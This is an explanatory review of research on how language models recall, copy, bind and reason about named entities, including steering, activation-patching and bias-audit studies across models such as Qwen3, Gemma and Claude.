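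Copying a name from the prompt into the answer relies on later layers than recall does. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, gave Qwen3-8B questions that, for example, introduce a friend as Einstein and then ask for the friend's name. They let only a window of 8 to 12 consecutive layers read the name. Windows in the first half of the model's 36 layers never produced a correct copy. Two groups of layers in the second half did nearly all the copying, one around layer 20 and the other near the end.

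The answer position also depends on the words around the name. He and colleagues stopped those words from attending to the name but still let the answer position attend to it. Almost half the time, the model gave a different name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". It had retained who the person was but not the wording of the name, so it supplied a name from stored knowledge.

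In two of the five kinds of prompt, the damage was worse. The model answered "Mouse" when asked for the name of a person called Nobel. In these prompts, the answer position attended much less to the name, and restoring that attention corrected almost all the outputs. Letting the surrounding words attend to the name in just two early layers also enabled the model to copy many of the names exactly. The words around a name can therefore affect how much attention the name gets later, even when they hold no information about it. These results come from one model and 100 names.

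### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model may have little or nothing to recall about a name, and the model's vectors for that name reflect this. Ferrando and colleagues studied these vectors with sparse autoencoders, which break a vector down into a few active directions from a very large set. People can often identify what a direction responds to. The researchers counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

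One direction inside the model was active almost only on known entities, such as Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another almost only on unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Both patterns held for players, films, songs and cities, and the clearest such directions were in the middle layers.

Researchers strengthened each direction while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B was running, a method called steering. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the model decline almost every question in a test on unknown entities. Strengthening the "known" direction led it to make up facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist.

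Steering also changed attention. The heads that fetch facts normally attend more to a known name than to an unknown one. Strengthening the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to famous names. The model therefore has less to recall about an unfamiliar name, and the heads that do the recalling also attend to it less.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a related mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable approximation of the model and used it to trace which internal features activate or suppress others. "Can't answer" features are active by default in any conversation with a user, but features for known entities suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, this suppression allowed the model to answer "Basketball". The name Michael Batkin caused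 no such suppression, and the model apologised instead of naming a sport. When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, such as chess.

This mechanism can go wrong when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

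Lindsey and colleagues note that their account is partial. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many interventions had an effect only when they were very strong. Their method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, July 2026) measured the effect of familiarity in more detail, using questions to Google's Gemma-4-12B about 126 Polish athletes: 42 well-known, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented. Brzezinka subtracted the average vector for the two unfamiliar groups from the average for the well-known group to get a single direction for familiarity, then added or subtracted this direction at one layer while the model answered. The table shows the share of questions the model declined.

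| Athletes | No steering | Steered towards familiar | Steered towards unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Real but obscure | 0.81 | 0.00 | not reported |
| Invented | 0.64 | 0.00 | not reported |

For the two unfamiliar groups together, the refusal rate fell from 0.73 to 0.00, and the model fluently invented biographies. Random directions of the same size never produced a refusal and often reduced the output to nonsense, so the effect depends on which direction is used.

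The experiment shows that this direction can control refusals, but not that the model's own sense of familiarity normally does, because the steering also acted on the answer as the model wrote it. The experiment also covered only one model and only athletes, and Brzezinka calculated the direction from the same athletes used in the test.

Many models have the signal but don't act on it. In Brzezinka's earlier study of a family of Polish models, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a simple probe separated famous from invented names almost perfectly, even in the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Yet the models wrote confident biographies of invented athletes. In the July study, the largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models each produced 1,600 answers without declining once. Gemma-4-12B declined in 52–64% of its answers about real people but only 3% of those about cities,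 which Brzezinka attributes to a policy of caution about biographies.

Familiarity also comes in degrees, at least in models with enough relevant training. In the largest Bielik model, the familiarity score rose with the number of views of an entity's Polish Wikipedia page (rank correlation 0.57). The share of correct answers also rose, from 6% for the least-viewed tenth of entities to 68% for the most-viewed tenth. In Gemma-4-12B, the correlation between familiarity and page views was only 0.09. Brzezinka compared one model before and after further training on Polish text, which raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28.

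### Keeping several names apart

If a prompt says that Anna Keller works for Porsche and Grace Okafor works for BMW, the model has to connect each person with the right employer, which researchers call binding.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three ways in which a model could find Okafor's employer:

- **By position:** it notes that Okafor belongs to the second pair and takes the employer from the second pair.
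- **By name:** it looks for the pair that contains "Grace Okafor" and takes the employer from there.
- **By a pointer to the answer:** an earlier step has already singled out BMW, and the model outputs it if it appears in the prompt.

Earlier research had mostly found evidence that models use position. The paper proposes the other two because using position can fail when a prompt contains many pairs.

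Alternatively, one token may hold information about two people at once. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, tested this in Qwen3-32B. They wrote 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters, with four sentences and one implied trait per character. They then trained a probe to predict the traits from the vectors at the full stops. At each full stop, the probe identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait with high accuracy. The model stored the two traits in nearly unrelated directions, which Bogdan and Lindsey call the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot.

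Patching experiments with shorter lists, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny.", tested whether the model uses this information. If the model uses what Bob's tokens hold about Alice, changing those tokens should change its answers about Alice.

In one experiment, researchers asked a model who came after Alice. The correct answer was Bob. In a second prompt, they swapped Alice and Carol, so that David came after Alice. They then copied the internal values at Bob's and David's tokens from the second prompt into the first. This moved the answer towards David, although the text of the first prompt still had Bob after Alice. Most of the effect came through the attention keys, so the model apparently finds Bob by attending to the token marked as coming after Alice.

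Other questions gave a different result. For a question about whether anybody in the list was tall, the researchers used a prompt in which nobody was, and copied in values from one in which Alice was. For a question about the tall character's name, they used two prompts, with Alice's and Carol's traits swapped from one to the other. They ran 200 trials of each kind.

| Question | Patching the characters' own tokens | Patching the tokens of the characters after them |
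|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Large effect | Clear effect |
| Is anybody tall? | "Yes" becomes more likely | Almost no effect |
| What is the tall character's name? | Answer changes | No effect |

Bob's tokens contain the information that Alice is tall. The model uses this information to compare adjacent characters, but not to answer a direct question about Alice. Bogdan and Lindsey asked the model whether any adjacent characters had opposite traits, and steered Bob's trait token as if the previous character had the opposite trait to Bob's. This made the model more likely to report opposite traits, but only when they changed the input to the feed-forward blocks, which suggests that those blocks make the comparison.

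This limit matters when a prompt's wording requires the model to store two facts at one token. Take "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." At "food", the model has to connect Alice with preparing it and Bob with consuming it. On 400 such prompts, Qwen3-32B did barely better than guessing, and much larger open models often failed. A model that stored only one of the two facts at each object and guessed the other would score 75%, so a model can score fairly well and still have this limit.

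Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also improved when the object came first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", because the model can then store each person's fact on a separate token. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did best on the original wording. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that such models may have better ways of binding, but they tested only these models' answers.

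### Names the model misreads

Binding and recall both depend on the model correctly identifying what kind of thing a name refers to. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) describes a test using more than 12,000 real but uncommon human names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, disease, mineral or bacterium. Albanir resembles Albania, Versache resembles Versace, and Adomite resembles the mineral adamite. The researchers put each name into short texts where it could refer to either a person or a thing, and asked 12 models to find the personal information.

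The models identified 20–40% fewer of these names as human than of common American first names. The texts were deliberately ambiguous, so the spelling was often the best clue, and reading "Albanir" as a place is not an absurd guess. But some errors contradicted the context. One model did not recognise that a woman called Italys was a person, even though the text referred to her as "she".

Such errors matter when a model has to remove names to protect privacy. Pham and colleagues also tested Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to summarise conversations without revealing who took part. When a text contained something that looked like an instruction, such as a request to keep an unusual word intact, Clio could be four times as likely to leave one of these names in its output.

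A model can also recognise an entity under one name and miss it under another. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, built a test called RedirectQA from Wikipedia's redirects, which send readers from an alternative name to the right article. It covers 14,672 facts and pairs each article's title with one or more other forms of the name, 15,888 in all. The question and the correct answer stay the same. These examples come from Pythia-12B, an open model:

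| Question | Article title | Answer | Other form | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | David Guetta | DJ (right) | Jack Back | actor (wrong) |
| Sport | José García Castro | baseball (wrong) | Pepillo II | soccer (right) |
| Birthplace | J. M. Coetzee | Cape Town (right) | J M Coetzee | Cape Town (right) |
| Occupation | Stan Coveleski | baseball player (right) | Stan Covaleski | actor (wrong) |

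All 13 models in the study sometimes answered correctly with one form of a name and incorrectly with another. Small changes in spelling, accents or punctuation did the least harm. Misspellings and other common errors did more, and alternative names and abbreviations did the most. Initials, such as "NYT" for *The New York Times*, were especially hard. Larger models were usually more consistent.

In a preliminary test on a different set of questions, Pythia-12B was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. That figure understates the problem because the model got nearly half the pairs wrong both times, which counts as consistent. Of the roughly 7,100 questions it answered correctly with the article title, it got about 40% wrong with the other name.

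Models partly connect the different forms of a name. Nishida and colleagues counted how often each form appeared in the training text of several models. Accuracy rose with the frequency of the form used in the question and with the total frequency of the entity under all its names. Training on text that mentions "David Guetta" may therefore help a little with questions about "Jack Back".

The study did not look inside the models, but its results fit the path of recall. "Jack Back" and "David Guetta" share no tokens, so the early layers have to connect "Jack Back" with the musician before they can add the right facts. Writing "J M Coetzee" without full stops leaves most of the name intact. The models may lack some of these connections. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names meant the same entity, it scored 52% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

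## Reasoning when familiar names are replaced

Pythia-12B failed on "Jack Back" because the model needed a fact that the prompt didn't contain. In many other tasks, the prompt contains everything the answer requires, and the names only label people and things. If Sofia has eleven apples and eats three, eight are left whoever Sofia is. A model that works from the text should do just as well when researchers replace her name throughout.

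Models are almost as accurate after a name is replaced if the name was only a label. Their accuracy falls more when the replacement also changes the numbers, disguises a famous puzzle or keeps them from using facts they already knew.

### Linda, horses and word problems

Prompts often show a few solved examples before the real question. *Robustness of Named-Entity Replacements for In-Context Learning* (Goodarzi, Kagita and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of changing the names in such examples, using two models and three reasoning tasks. Accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +8.0 percentage points, depending on the names chosen. The paper suggests picking the names for each task by trial and error, like any other setting.

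Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, call this kind of sensitivity token bias. A model has it if changing some tokens, while keeping the logic of the task, shifts its answers in a predictable direction. Their best-known example uses the Linda problem from psychology, which describes Linda as a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. When asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, people tend to choose the second option. That option can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. GPT-4 answered a similar question correctly after seeing the Linda problem as a solved example, but got it wrong when the researchers rewrote the example to be about "Bob".

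A single case like this could be chance, so Jiang and colleagues compared many pairs of problems. Let a be the number of pairs in which the model solves only the original, and b the number in which it solves only the altered version. Pairs with the same result on both sides don't count. The test statistic is

**z = (a − b) / √(a + b)**

If the change makes no difference, a and b should be about equal and z close to zero. With invented counts of 30 and 10, z is 20/√40, or about 3.2, a value that chance would produce less than once in 500 trials. One of the problems tested this way is to find how many races it takes to identify the three fastest of 25 horses when only five can run at a time. GPT-4 and Claude solved the original significantly more often than versions with other animals or other numbers.

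These puzzles are familiar and probably appear with their solutions many times in the training text. The names help the models match a prompt to the puzzle, although neither model needs any information about Linda or horses to solve these problems.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of changing names and numbers separately. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, into templates, generated 50 versions of each and tested 25 models. When they changed only the names, scores varied noticeably between sets of versions but stayed fairly close to the score on the original questions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more, and changing both lowered them further. The researchers suggest that some of the original questions had leaked into the models' training data, which would make the original scores too high.

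### MemoReason

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) uses names that models know well, unlike the names in school problems, which mean nothing in particular. The researchers prepared 12 questions about each of 100 short documents, mostly the introductions of Wikipedia articles on famous topics such as the Apollo programme. They made ten fictitious versions of every document by replacing its people, places, organisations, numbers and dates. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the new names, and the researchers checked that none of them already existed. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, events stayed in the same order, and if a text reported fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up.

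One fictitious document dates Velanthor's liberation to 1938 and the founding of its Sovereign Pact Stability Council to 1949. When asked for the number of years between the two events, one small model answered 9 instead of 11.

A quarter of the questions only ask for something the document states. The rest require arithmetic, reasoning about dates or some other inference. Within each type, a third of the questions have answers that change with the replacements, a third have answers that stay the same, and a third have no answer in the document, so the model should decline.

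The table shows overall accuracy for the nine models, followed by the change in accuracy on reasoning questions, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Model | Original documents | Fictitious documents | Reasoning, answer changes | Reasoning, answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | −7.8* | −1.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.67% | 90.28% | −8.0* | +0.4 |
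| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.75% | 88.80% | −6.6* | −1.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.75% | 87.65% | −7.0* | −3.3* |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 89.08% | 86.34% | −6.5* | −4.2* |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.25% | 85.91% | −6.5* | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | −6.6* | +1.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | −8.1* | −3.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.25% | 66.42% | −7.8* | −6.0* |

Every model did 6.5 to 8.1 points worse when the answer changed with the entities, but only three did significantly worse when the answer stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest accuracy on both versions, but its overall error rate rose by a factor of 1.78, from 4.33% to 7.70%, the largest proportional increase of any model.

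The drop also occurs on questions that only ask for a fact in the document. When the answer changed, all nine models did worse on these questions, six of them significantly. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, lost 7.8 points on them and 8.0 on the reasoning questions. Familiar content seems to help models even with finding and repeating a stated fact. Part of the difficulty may be reproducing an unfamiliar name, since rare names are harder for a model to rebuild from its internal vectors.

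Replacement also helped in some cases. Of the questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in the fictitious documents, it answered 2.1% incorrectly in the originals. The reverse was more common, as it missed the fictitious versions of 5.5% of the questions it answered correctly in the originals.

### Copying the original answer

A model might ignore the document and answer from stored knowledge. It would then do well on real documents but give the original document's answer on fictitious ones. Tighidet and colleagues looked for such answers among the models' mistakes and report a rate of only 1.0% to 3.2% on reasoning questions.

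These percentages probably understate copying because, according to the paper's appendix, each is an average over questions that counts a question as zero if the model never got it wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 325 wrong answers to the reasoning questions whose answers changed. Its reported rate of 2.0% could mean that it copied about 6 to 60 of them, or 2% to 19%. The same calculation gives a lower maximum for each of the other models, so copying accounts for a minority of errors at most.

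A model might also have nothing to recall about unfamiliar names, so the researchers kept the real names in four models' prompts and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate stayed about the same, at 2.0% to 3.2%.

More reasoning didn't close the gap between original and fictitious documents either. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B has three settings for reasoning effort:

| Effort | Original documents | Fictitious documents | Gap |
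|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75% | 87.65% | 3.10 |
| Medium | 94.25% | 89.90% | 4.35 |
| High | 92.67% | 88.31% | 4.36 |

The gap is significant at every setting, but the differences between the three gaps are small enough to be chance. The two OLMo models give a similar result. On reasoning questions, the version trained to write out its working outscored the other by 15.00 points with the original documents and 12.62 points with the fictitious ones, so it gained less from its reasoning when the content was unfamiliar.

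### Names or numbers

MemoReason replaces numbers and dates along with names, so the main result doesn't show the effect of unfamiliar names alone. Tighidet and colleagues tested the two kinds of replacement separately on three models, using the 400 questions whose answers stay the same. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, and asterisks again mark significant changes.

| Model | Names only | Numbers and dates only | Both |
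|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | −3.78* | −0.60 | −4.60* |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −1.33 | −0.75 | −2.80 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | −1.73 | −4.45* | −3.95* |

On questions whose answers stay the same, names mattered more for one model and numbers for another, while the third had no significant change. The large drops in accuracy were on questions whose answers change, and the paper's counts of wrong answers suggest that new numbers and dates cause much of the decline. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on the original documents corresponds to about 90 wrong answers in 3,000 attempts at these reasoning questions. It gave 307 wrong answers when only the numbers and dates were new and 325 when the names were new as well. Qwen3.5 35B gave more wrong answers when only the numbers and dates were new (825) than when the names were new as well (745). OLMo 3 7B Think gave fewer (854 against 994), so names seem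 to matter more for that model.

Even this comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the numbers, because a real name beside a false date creates a knowledge conflict, which can itself cause errors.

The same kind of conflict could explain a dip that Tighidet and colleagues found when they replaced a random subset of the entities. In six of seven models, accuracy was lowest with 50% to 80% of the entities replaced, then recovered by 0.42 to 0.87 points when all of them were. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, fell from 95.67% to 91.88% at 80% replacement, then rose to 92.30% at full replacement. If unfamiliarity were the only problem, accuracy should be lowest at full replacement.

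For example, a half-changed document might keep Neil Armstrong's name but have him land on the Moon in 1974. The name still leads the model to recall 1969, which contradicts the text. Replacing the name too removes much of this conflict. This explanation is plausible, but the recoveries are all under one point, and the researchers didn't establish that they are larger than chance.

If familiarity with names causes the drop, the drop should be larger for documents whose names appear more often in training. Tighidet and colleagues checked this for OLMo 3 7B Think, whose training text is public, and found no clear relationship (correlation −0.10, 95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.03). This is only weak evidence against the idea because nearly all the documents cover famous topics, and an average over a document's names is a rough measure of how well the model knows them.

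### Real words and invented ones

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested whether models revise their conclusions correctly as new facts arrive. They wrote their problems with invented words, such as "viatud" and "romsan", so that models couldn't answer from stored knowledge. To check whether the invented words themselves affected the results, they also gave seven models the same problems with real objects, such as "concert guitar" and "mandolin". The rules, the order of the facts and the correct answers stayed the same.

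The problems came in three forms. Some gave general rules with exceptions. Others described a single chain of categories, each inheriting properties from the one above unless a new fact blocked them. In the third form, the categories branched, and blocking a property on one branch did not affect the others. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when real words replaced invented ones.

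| Model | Rules with exceptions | Single chain | Branching tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | −2.9 | −5.8 | +2.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.5 | +13.9 | +5.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | +1.8 | −5.8 | +16.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | −2.3 | −4.7 | +24.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | −0.5 | 0.0 | +14.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.4 | +3.5 | +8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.8 | −7.0 | +5.7 |

Sadhu and colleagues conclude that real words neither reliably help nor harm. This conclusion fits the results for the first two forms, where the changes are mostly small and go in both directions. The larger changes on single chains come from only 86 answers per model, so one answer shifts the score by more than a percentage point. The conclusion doesn't fit the results for the branching trees, where all seven models did better with real words. Sadhu and colleagues call these gains insignificant, but a gain of 24 points over 1,072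 answers is hard to attribute to chance.

Real words may help with trees because a model has already learned the distinctions between branches. Having learned that a mandolin isn't a guitar could help it avoid applying a fact about one to the other. With made-up words like "viatud" and "romsan", it has to keep track of the whole structure using only the prompt. The words in the check also name kinds of object rather than particular people or places, so the check is only indirect evidence about named entities.

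Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, used people's names only as labels. A typical prompt states that Savir is probably going to be at a party and asks whether it is true that Savir might be there. They compared names from seven nationality groups with the letters X and Y in 29 models, mostly with written reasoning switched off. In 23 of the models, accuracy with each group of names was within 4.7 points of accuracy with the letters. Claude Opus 4.7's largest difference was 4.8 points, in favour of Russian names.

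The wording of the question mattered far more. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 78.1% of the time when questions began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but only 20.8% when they used "not correct" or "not valid". Some of that drop may be because "Is it not correct that...?" often invites agreement in English.

A model can be little affected by names and still reason badly. Many of the 29 models leaned heavily towards "yes" or "no" whatever the question, and a model that always answers "yes" gets the same score with any name. Only nine did better than chance both on questions where the right answer was "yes" and on those where it was "no". Names can also change whether a model answers at all. DeepSeek-R1 7B gave no usable answer to 46% of the questions with Indian names and 87% of those with Japanese names, although its accuracy on the questions it answered varied by only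 about six points.

### Implausible nouns and disguised puzzles

Replacements do more damage when they make the text implausible. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) tested five open models on 81 logic problems in which earlier researchers had swapped key nouns for unlikely ones without changing the right answer. When the models answered directly, accuracy fell by 11 to 41 points, with the largest drop in Mistral 7B, from 85% to 44%. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the difference was no longer significant in three of the five, and Qwen2.5 32B scored 90% on the altered problems against 89% on the originals. Mistral 7B still lost 26 points, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 20.

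Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, went further and rewrote the whole story around classic probability puzzles. They tested models from eight developers, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without written reasoning. For all but one puzzle, nearly all the models were close to perfect on the classic version, but accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when the same mathematics appeared in a new story. Models without written reasoning did worst. Some of the stronger models identified the original puzzle despite the new story, so the fall may understate how much models rely on recognition. But a new story can also be harder to follow, which may explain part of the fall.

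One of the altered puzzles reverses the right answer. In the classic Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door that hides no prize, and the contestant should switch to the remaining door. In the new version, two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, but the contestant wants a particular "golden sheep", which the host can't tell from the ordinary one. The host opens one of the other doors at random from those that hide a sheep, and it turns out to be the ordinary sheep. There are three equally likely starting points:

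- **The contestant picked the golden sheep.** The host must reveal the ordinary sheep.
- **The contestant picked the car.** The host reveals the ordinary sheep half the time.
- **The contestant picked the ordinary sheep.** The host can't reveal it, so this case is ruled out.

The first case is therefore twice as likely as the second, so the contestant should keep the original door, which has a two-thirds chance of hiding the golden sheep. Several models wrongly recommended switching because they recognised the puzzle.

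### How the results fit together

The size of the effect seems to depend on what else a model loses when a name is replaced. Replacing Savir with X removes little more than a label, and accuracy barely changes. Replacing "Linda" or rewriting the Monty Hall problem can remove the cue a model uses to choose a known solution. Real words in a branching tree may supply part of the structure that the model would otherwise have to work out.

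MemoReason instead removes the help a model gets from stored knowledge. In a real document, the text and the model's stored knowledge usually agree, so a model that misreads the text may still arrive at the right answer. In a fictitious document, it has only the text. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.6 misreads the text on about 11% of the reasoning questions in both versions, but when the document is real, it still answers 8 of every 11 of those questions correctly from stored knowledge. Its error rate would then be 3% on real documents and 11% on fictitious ones, close to the actual figures, even though it reasoned from the text equally well in both. This would also explain why accuracy changed less when the answer stayed the same and why most mistakes didn't repeat the original fact. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and an unfamiliar document could also be harder to read.

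Written reasoning seems to help most when the difficulty is an implausible statement or a misleading resemblance, because the model can work through the text step by step. Reasoning can't make up for knowledge the model lacks, which may be why it didn't close the gap in MemoReason.

The effect has persisted in recent commercial models, though the experiments don't cover the latest releases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best scores in MemoReason but still lost 7.8 points on reasoning questions whose answers changed, about as much as models that made several times as many mistakes. This drop doesn't show that such models can't reason. Avena and colleagues point out that AI has produced new research results in mathematics for which no stored solution existed.

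## Judgements that shift with a name

Language models also rate, rank and decide. A bank might ask one how risky a company looks, or an employer might ask whether to interview an applicant. In such tasks, a name can bias the answer as well as cause mistakes, so that a model gives Sweden a better rating than North Korea for the same text.

### An audit of politicians, countries and companies

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, had GPT-5.1 write about 12,300 sentences with a gap for a name. They filled the gap with the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and territories, or 1,200 companies. Each kind of entity had four tasks, such as judging a politician's leadership, a country's credibility or a company's financial risk. Sixteen open models labelled the sentences in English, Russian and Chinese under four prompt formats,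 which gave 1.9 billion data points.

The wording is supposed to determine the label. In one example sentence, a country presents an ambitious policy plan, but its funding claims do not hold up when partners ask for verification. The correct label is "not credible", whether the country is Sweden or Algeria.

The bias score takes three steps:

1. Every label has a weight, which is higher for more favourable labels. "Credible" has a weight of 2 and "not credible" a weight of 1. The raw score s is the sum of each label's weight times the probability the model gives it.
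2. The raw score is then standardised within the sentence: **δ = (s − μ) / σ**. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores for all the names in that sentence.
3. The average of δ over all the sentences in a task is the name's bias score for that task. Averaging over tasks gives its overall score.

The table works through two sentences for Sweden, with invented probabilities.

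| | Clear sentence | Harder sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of "credible", all countries | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Probability of "credible" for Sweden | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Average raw score (μ) | 1.02 | 1.50 |
| Raw score for Sweden (s) | 1.04 | 1.60 |
| Standardised score (δ) | +2.0 | +0.5 |

Sweden's bias score over the two sentences is +1.25. Most of it comes from the clear sentence, where the name moved the probability by only two percentage points. The model would still answer "not credible" to that sentence for almost any country. The ten-point shift in the harder sentence adds only a quarter as much to the score.

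In every sentence the standardised scores have a standard deviation of 1, however small the underlying shifts are. A name therefore gets a high or low average by moving the answer in the same direction in many sentences, and the score doesn't show how far the answer moved. With that in mind, these are the main patterns:

| Group | Average score | Comparison group | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
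| Centre, centre-left and left-wing politicians | +0.040 | Right-wing and far-right politicians | −0.052 |
| Female politicians | +0.075 | Male politicians | −0.019 |
| Western industrialised countries | +0.277 | Global South | −0.053 |
| Western companies | +0.045 | Companies from the Global South | −0.023 |
| Retail companies | +0.054 | Pharmaceutical, property and defence companies | −0.044 |

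Individual names had scores much further from zero. North Korea was lowest at −1.26, while Sweden had +0.62. Donald Trump had −0.87 and Jacinda Ardern +0.55. Among companies, scores ranged from −0.59 for PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, to +0.82 for Google.

Whether the models favoured a name sometimes depended on the task, which a single overall score hides. Israel averaged +0.149 on three tasks but −0.427 when the models judged breaches of international law. Financial companies scored well on the quality of their products and badly on regulatory violations. Far-right politicians even scored slightly higher than the others on leadership (0.017 against −0.003).

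For less prominent politicians, the models may be reacting to little more than a first name. Elbouanani and colleagues found that the pairs the models treated most alike included Rafael Palacios and Rafael Aguilar, and Jacek Ozdoba and Jacek Zalek. The models often treated these pairs more alike than members of the same party.

### How often the label changed

The audit does not report how often a name changed a label, so the nearest evidence is the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. Most names had scores close to the average, and none was much higher. The score for North Korea was 0.10 below average overall and 0.16 below on credibility, so the name must have changed some labels there. A favourable bias also causes errors when the text is unfavourable. For Alexei Navalny, whose bias score was strongly positive, the F1 score was 0.03 below average.

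An earlier paper, *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025), measured changes in the label itself. The researchers put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news and asked seven models, in six languages, whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative about the person. They then calculated the entropy of the labels for each sentence, which is zero if every name gets the same label and 0.47 bits if 90% of the names get "neutral" and 10% get "negative". The average entropy was above zero in all 42 combinations of model and language.

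In the audit, instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) lowered the average size of the bias scores from 0.432 to 0.346, and larger models had larger scores than smaller ones (0.105 against 0.076). By the audit's own scale, the effect of instruction tuning is negligible and the effect of model size is small. The audit also gives 0.432 and 0.346 as figures for the variation between languages, which is a different quantity, so one of the two uses may be a mistake.

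Because of the standardisation, these comparisons mainly show how consistently a model favours the same names. The 2025 test didn't standardise its sentiment scores this way, and the larger models in that test also leaned further towards left-wing politicians and against far-right ones. The finding about size is therefore better supported than the finding about tuning.

### The Mary Mallon experiment

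An average score doesn't show whether a name's effect depends on the other facts in the prompt. A researcher tested this in an experiment posted on an online forum in 2026, using the name of Mary Mallon, or "Typhoid Mary", a cook famous as the first known symptomless carrier of typhoid in the United States.

The prompt described an invented outbreak and asked Llama 3.1 8B whether the information was sufficient to justify public health action. The researcher varied four facts about the suspected source:

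- **Laboratory result:** negative, unknown or positive.
- **Occupation:** cook, waiter or carpenter.
- **Symptoms:** present or absent.
- **Bacterium:** the one that causes typhoid or the one that causes cholera.

With no name in the prompt, the model was sensibly more likely to answer "yes" given a positive result, symptoms or a job involving food. Adding one of 33 common American names changed little, as did adding one of three near-miss spellings (Mallan, Mallen and Mallun). But the name "Mary Mallon" raised the log odds of "yes".

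The amount the name added to the log odds depended on the laboratory result. It was largest when the result was positive, smaller when it was unknown, and smallest when it was negative, where it was sometimes too small to distinguish from noise.

Some of the differences matched Mallon's story. In the typhoid scenarios, the name had more effect when the cook had no symptoms than when the cook had them, although symptoms are normally a stronger reason to act. In the cholera scenarios, the name had more effect when the cook had symptoms.

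The researcher then used activation patching to trace the effect in the scenario with a symptom-free cook and a positive typhoid test. "Mallon" and "Mallan" differ only in their last token, which is "on" in "Mallon". Each patch copied the values at one token from the Mallan prompt into the Mallon prompt. The table shows how much of the extra log odds each patch removed.

| Layer | Token patched | Effect removed |
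|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | "on" | 100% |
| 6 | "on" | 71% |
| 6 | The closing bracket after the name | 21% |
| 12 | The decision token, where the model answers | 12% |
| 17 | The decision token | More than 90% |
| 26 | The decision token | 100% |

Between roughly layers 7 and 17, most of the effect passed through the tokens just before the decision token. Later mentions of the typhoid bacterium contributed a little, and the word "positive" had no notable role of its own. By layer 26, patching earlier tokens could no longer undo the effect. This resembles the usual path of factual recall, although the model was not asked for a fact about Mallon.

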